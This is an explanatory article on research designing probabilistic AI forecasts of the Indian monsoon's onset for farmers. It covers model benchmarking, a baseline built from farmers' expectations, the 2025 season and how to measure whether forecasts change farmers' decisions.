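*Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making* (Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues, 2026) takes its definition of the monsoon's start from agronomy. Under this definition, the monsoon starts on the first day of a five-day wet spell that brings at least as much rain as a typical wet spell in that place, provided that no ten-day period with less than 5 mm of rain follows within 30 days.

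Focus groups showed that farmers generally didn't regard rain in April or May as the monsoon, even when it met the definition, so a forecast of it would probably not have affected their plans. The team therefore counted only dates after the monsoon had reached Kerala, in the far south, as declared by the India Meteorological Department. Rainfall data could not have revealed this problem, because it concerned what farmers meant by "monsoon".

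To choose among models, Masiwal, Aitken and colleagues (2026) compared six AI models and one conventional physics-based model in *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access*. Developers often judge weather models by measures such as air pressure patterns high in the atmosphere, which are of little use to a farmer. Masiwal and colleagues measured how many days off each model's forecasts were, how often it missed the start of the monsoon and how often it predicted the start much too early.

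The monsoon starts once a year, so the recent test period of 2019 to 2024 provided only six starts for each place. To add more, the researchers ran the openly available models on weather from 1965 to 1978, which predates most of the training data. For forecasts up to 15 days ahead in India's main monsoon region, most models were about two days more accurate than the historical average date. No model was best on every measure and in every region. The team chose NeuralGCM, from Google, and AIFS, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, partly for practical reasons related to running them in real time.

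### A standard based on what farmers already know

Forecasters usually compare a model with the historical record. Aitken and colleagues saw that this makes a forecast look more useful than it is, because the historical average leaves out what farmers already know. By late June, for example, a farmer whose fields are still dry knows that the monsoon hasn't come.

They built what they call an evolving-expectations model to represent the farmer's position. It takes the dates on which the monsoon began in past years and discards those that have already gone by. For one area in central India, the historical record gives a 9 per cent chance that the monsoon will start in the week after 26 June. If it hasn't started by 26 June, that chance rises to 42 per cent. By Bayes' rule, these figures imply that the monsoon starts there after 26 June in about 21 per cent of years (0.09/0.42).

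The difference matters most for farmers who take a forecast at face value. A farmer who trusted the figure of 9 per cent would be worse informed than if he had looked at his fields. Aitken and colleagues proved that a forecast won't harm such farmers on average if its probabilities are accurate and it already includes what they know. They therefore argued that nobody should send out a forecast that can't beat the evolving-expectations model.

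By that standard, the AI models on their own failed when forecasting more than a week ahead. The team therefore combined them with the evolving-expectations model. A statistical formula, fitted to past years, turned the farmer's likely expectations and the rain predicted by both AI models into probabilities for each of the next four weeks. It gave a predicted wet spell more weight at times of year when such spells usually mark the real start of the monsoon. Measured by the squared error of its probabilities, the combined forecast improved on the evolving-expectations model by about 15 per cent one week ahead, and by smaller amounts up to four weeks ahead.

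The evolving-expectations model represents what farmers believe, but it contains almost no information about people, only 124 years of rainfall records and the assumption that a farmer can tell whether it has rained. The Human-Centered Weather Forecasts Initiative (2025), the University of Chicago group that worked on the programme, says farmers usually rely on past knowledge and word of mouth, so their real expectations no doubt differ from the model's. The model was still good enough to keep the team from sending out forecasts that were less informative than what many farmers already knew.

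### The messages and the 2025 season

Aitken and colleagues used Blackwell's theorem to argue for sending probabilities instead of advice, because the ministry couldn't know how much risk each farmer could bear. Each of the 28 squares on the forecast map was roughly 220 km from north to south and had about 1.4 million recipients on average.

Farmers also had to understand the probabilities, so Precision Development (2025), a non-profit that sends farmers advice by phone, led the design of the messages and tested them with farmers, in partnership with the ministry. Aitken and colleagues describe focus groups aimed at making the probabilities easier to understand. This step drew more than any other on knowledge of how farmers read, and it was separate from the weather modelling.

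The 2025 season was a hard test of the forecasts. The monsoon reached the Indian mainland on 24 May, eight days early, and then stopped moving north for more than two weeks. A farmer who heard about the early arrival might have expected rain soon. Both AI models had predicted the pause, and the combined forecast was about as accurate as in a normal year.

Some messages arrived too late to be useful. In seven squares, the monsoon had already started by the agricultural definition before any forecast went out, and in five others one message went out between one and three days after the start. After discussions with the people involved, the team had agreed to keep sending forecasts until the Meteorological Department declared that the monsoon had covered at least half of a square. The department uses a different definition, so farmers could receive a forecast of the monsoon's start after it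 had already started in their fields. This problem came from using two official definitions, and a better weather model wouldn't have prevented it.

The Meteorological Department has since launched its own AI-assisted forecast, which it issues every Wednesday for up to four weeks ahead. Outlook Business reports that the forecast gives probabilities for individual blocks (subdivisions of a district) and has an error of around four days.

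### Measuring what farmers did

Google's *How AI is helping 38 million farmers with advance weather predictions* (2025) credits the programme with helping farmers decide when to plant, whether to buy more seed and whether to switch crops. Google supplied one of the models, so it isn't neutral. The results that Aitken and colleagues report for 2025 cover the accuracy of the forecasts, not farmers' decisions. The best evidence that forecasts affect decisions comes from the earlier experiments that led the team to choose the monsoon, in which farmers changed their plans after receiving forecasts of its start.

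Aitken and colleagues show that harvests can be a misleading measure of whether a forecast helps farmers. In their example, a farmer earns 100 in a normal year and nothing in a drought, which happens one year in ten. With insurance, he would earn 81 in a normal year and 16 in a drought. Without a forecast, he is better off not buying insurance, and he earns 90 on average. A forecast then warns him of drought in one year out of five, and half of the warnings are correct. If he buys insurance only after a warning, his average income falls slightly, to 89.7. But his average welfare, which the example assumes is the square root of his income, rises from 9.0 to 9.3 because he no longer has years with nothing. A researcher who measured only income would conclude that the forecast had harmed him.

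A single season also provides only one outcome for judging a forecast. If the forecast puts the chance of a flood at 80 per cent and the river stays low, every farmer who took precautions will seem to have wasted money, and surveying more farmers will not change that.

Aitken and colleagues recommend measuring whether farmers change their decisions. They prove that a changed decision is a sign that the farmer can expect to benefit, under certain conditions, one of which is that he has understood the forecast. A farmer who reads "a 30 per cent chance of rain starting next week" as a promise of a dry week may also change his plans, and researchers surveying planting dates would count him as a success. To tell farmers who understood the forecast from those who misread it, an interviewer would need to ask what chance the message gave before asking what they planted.
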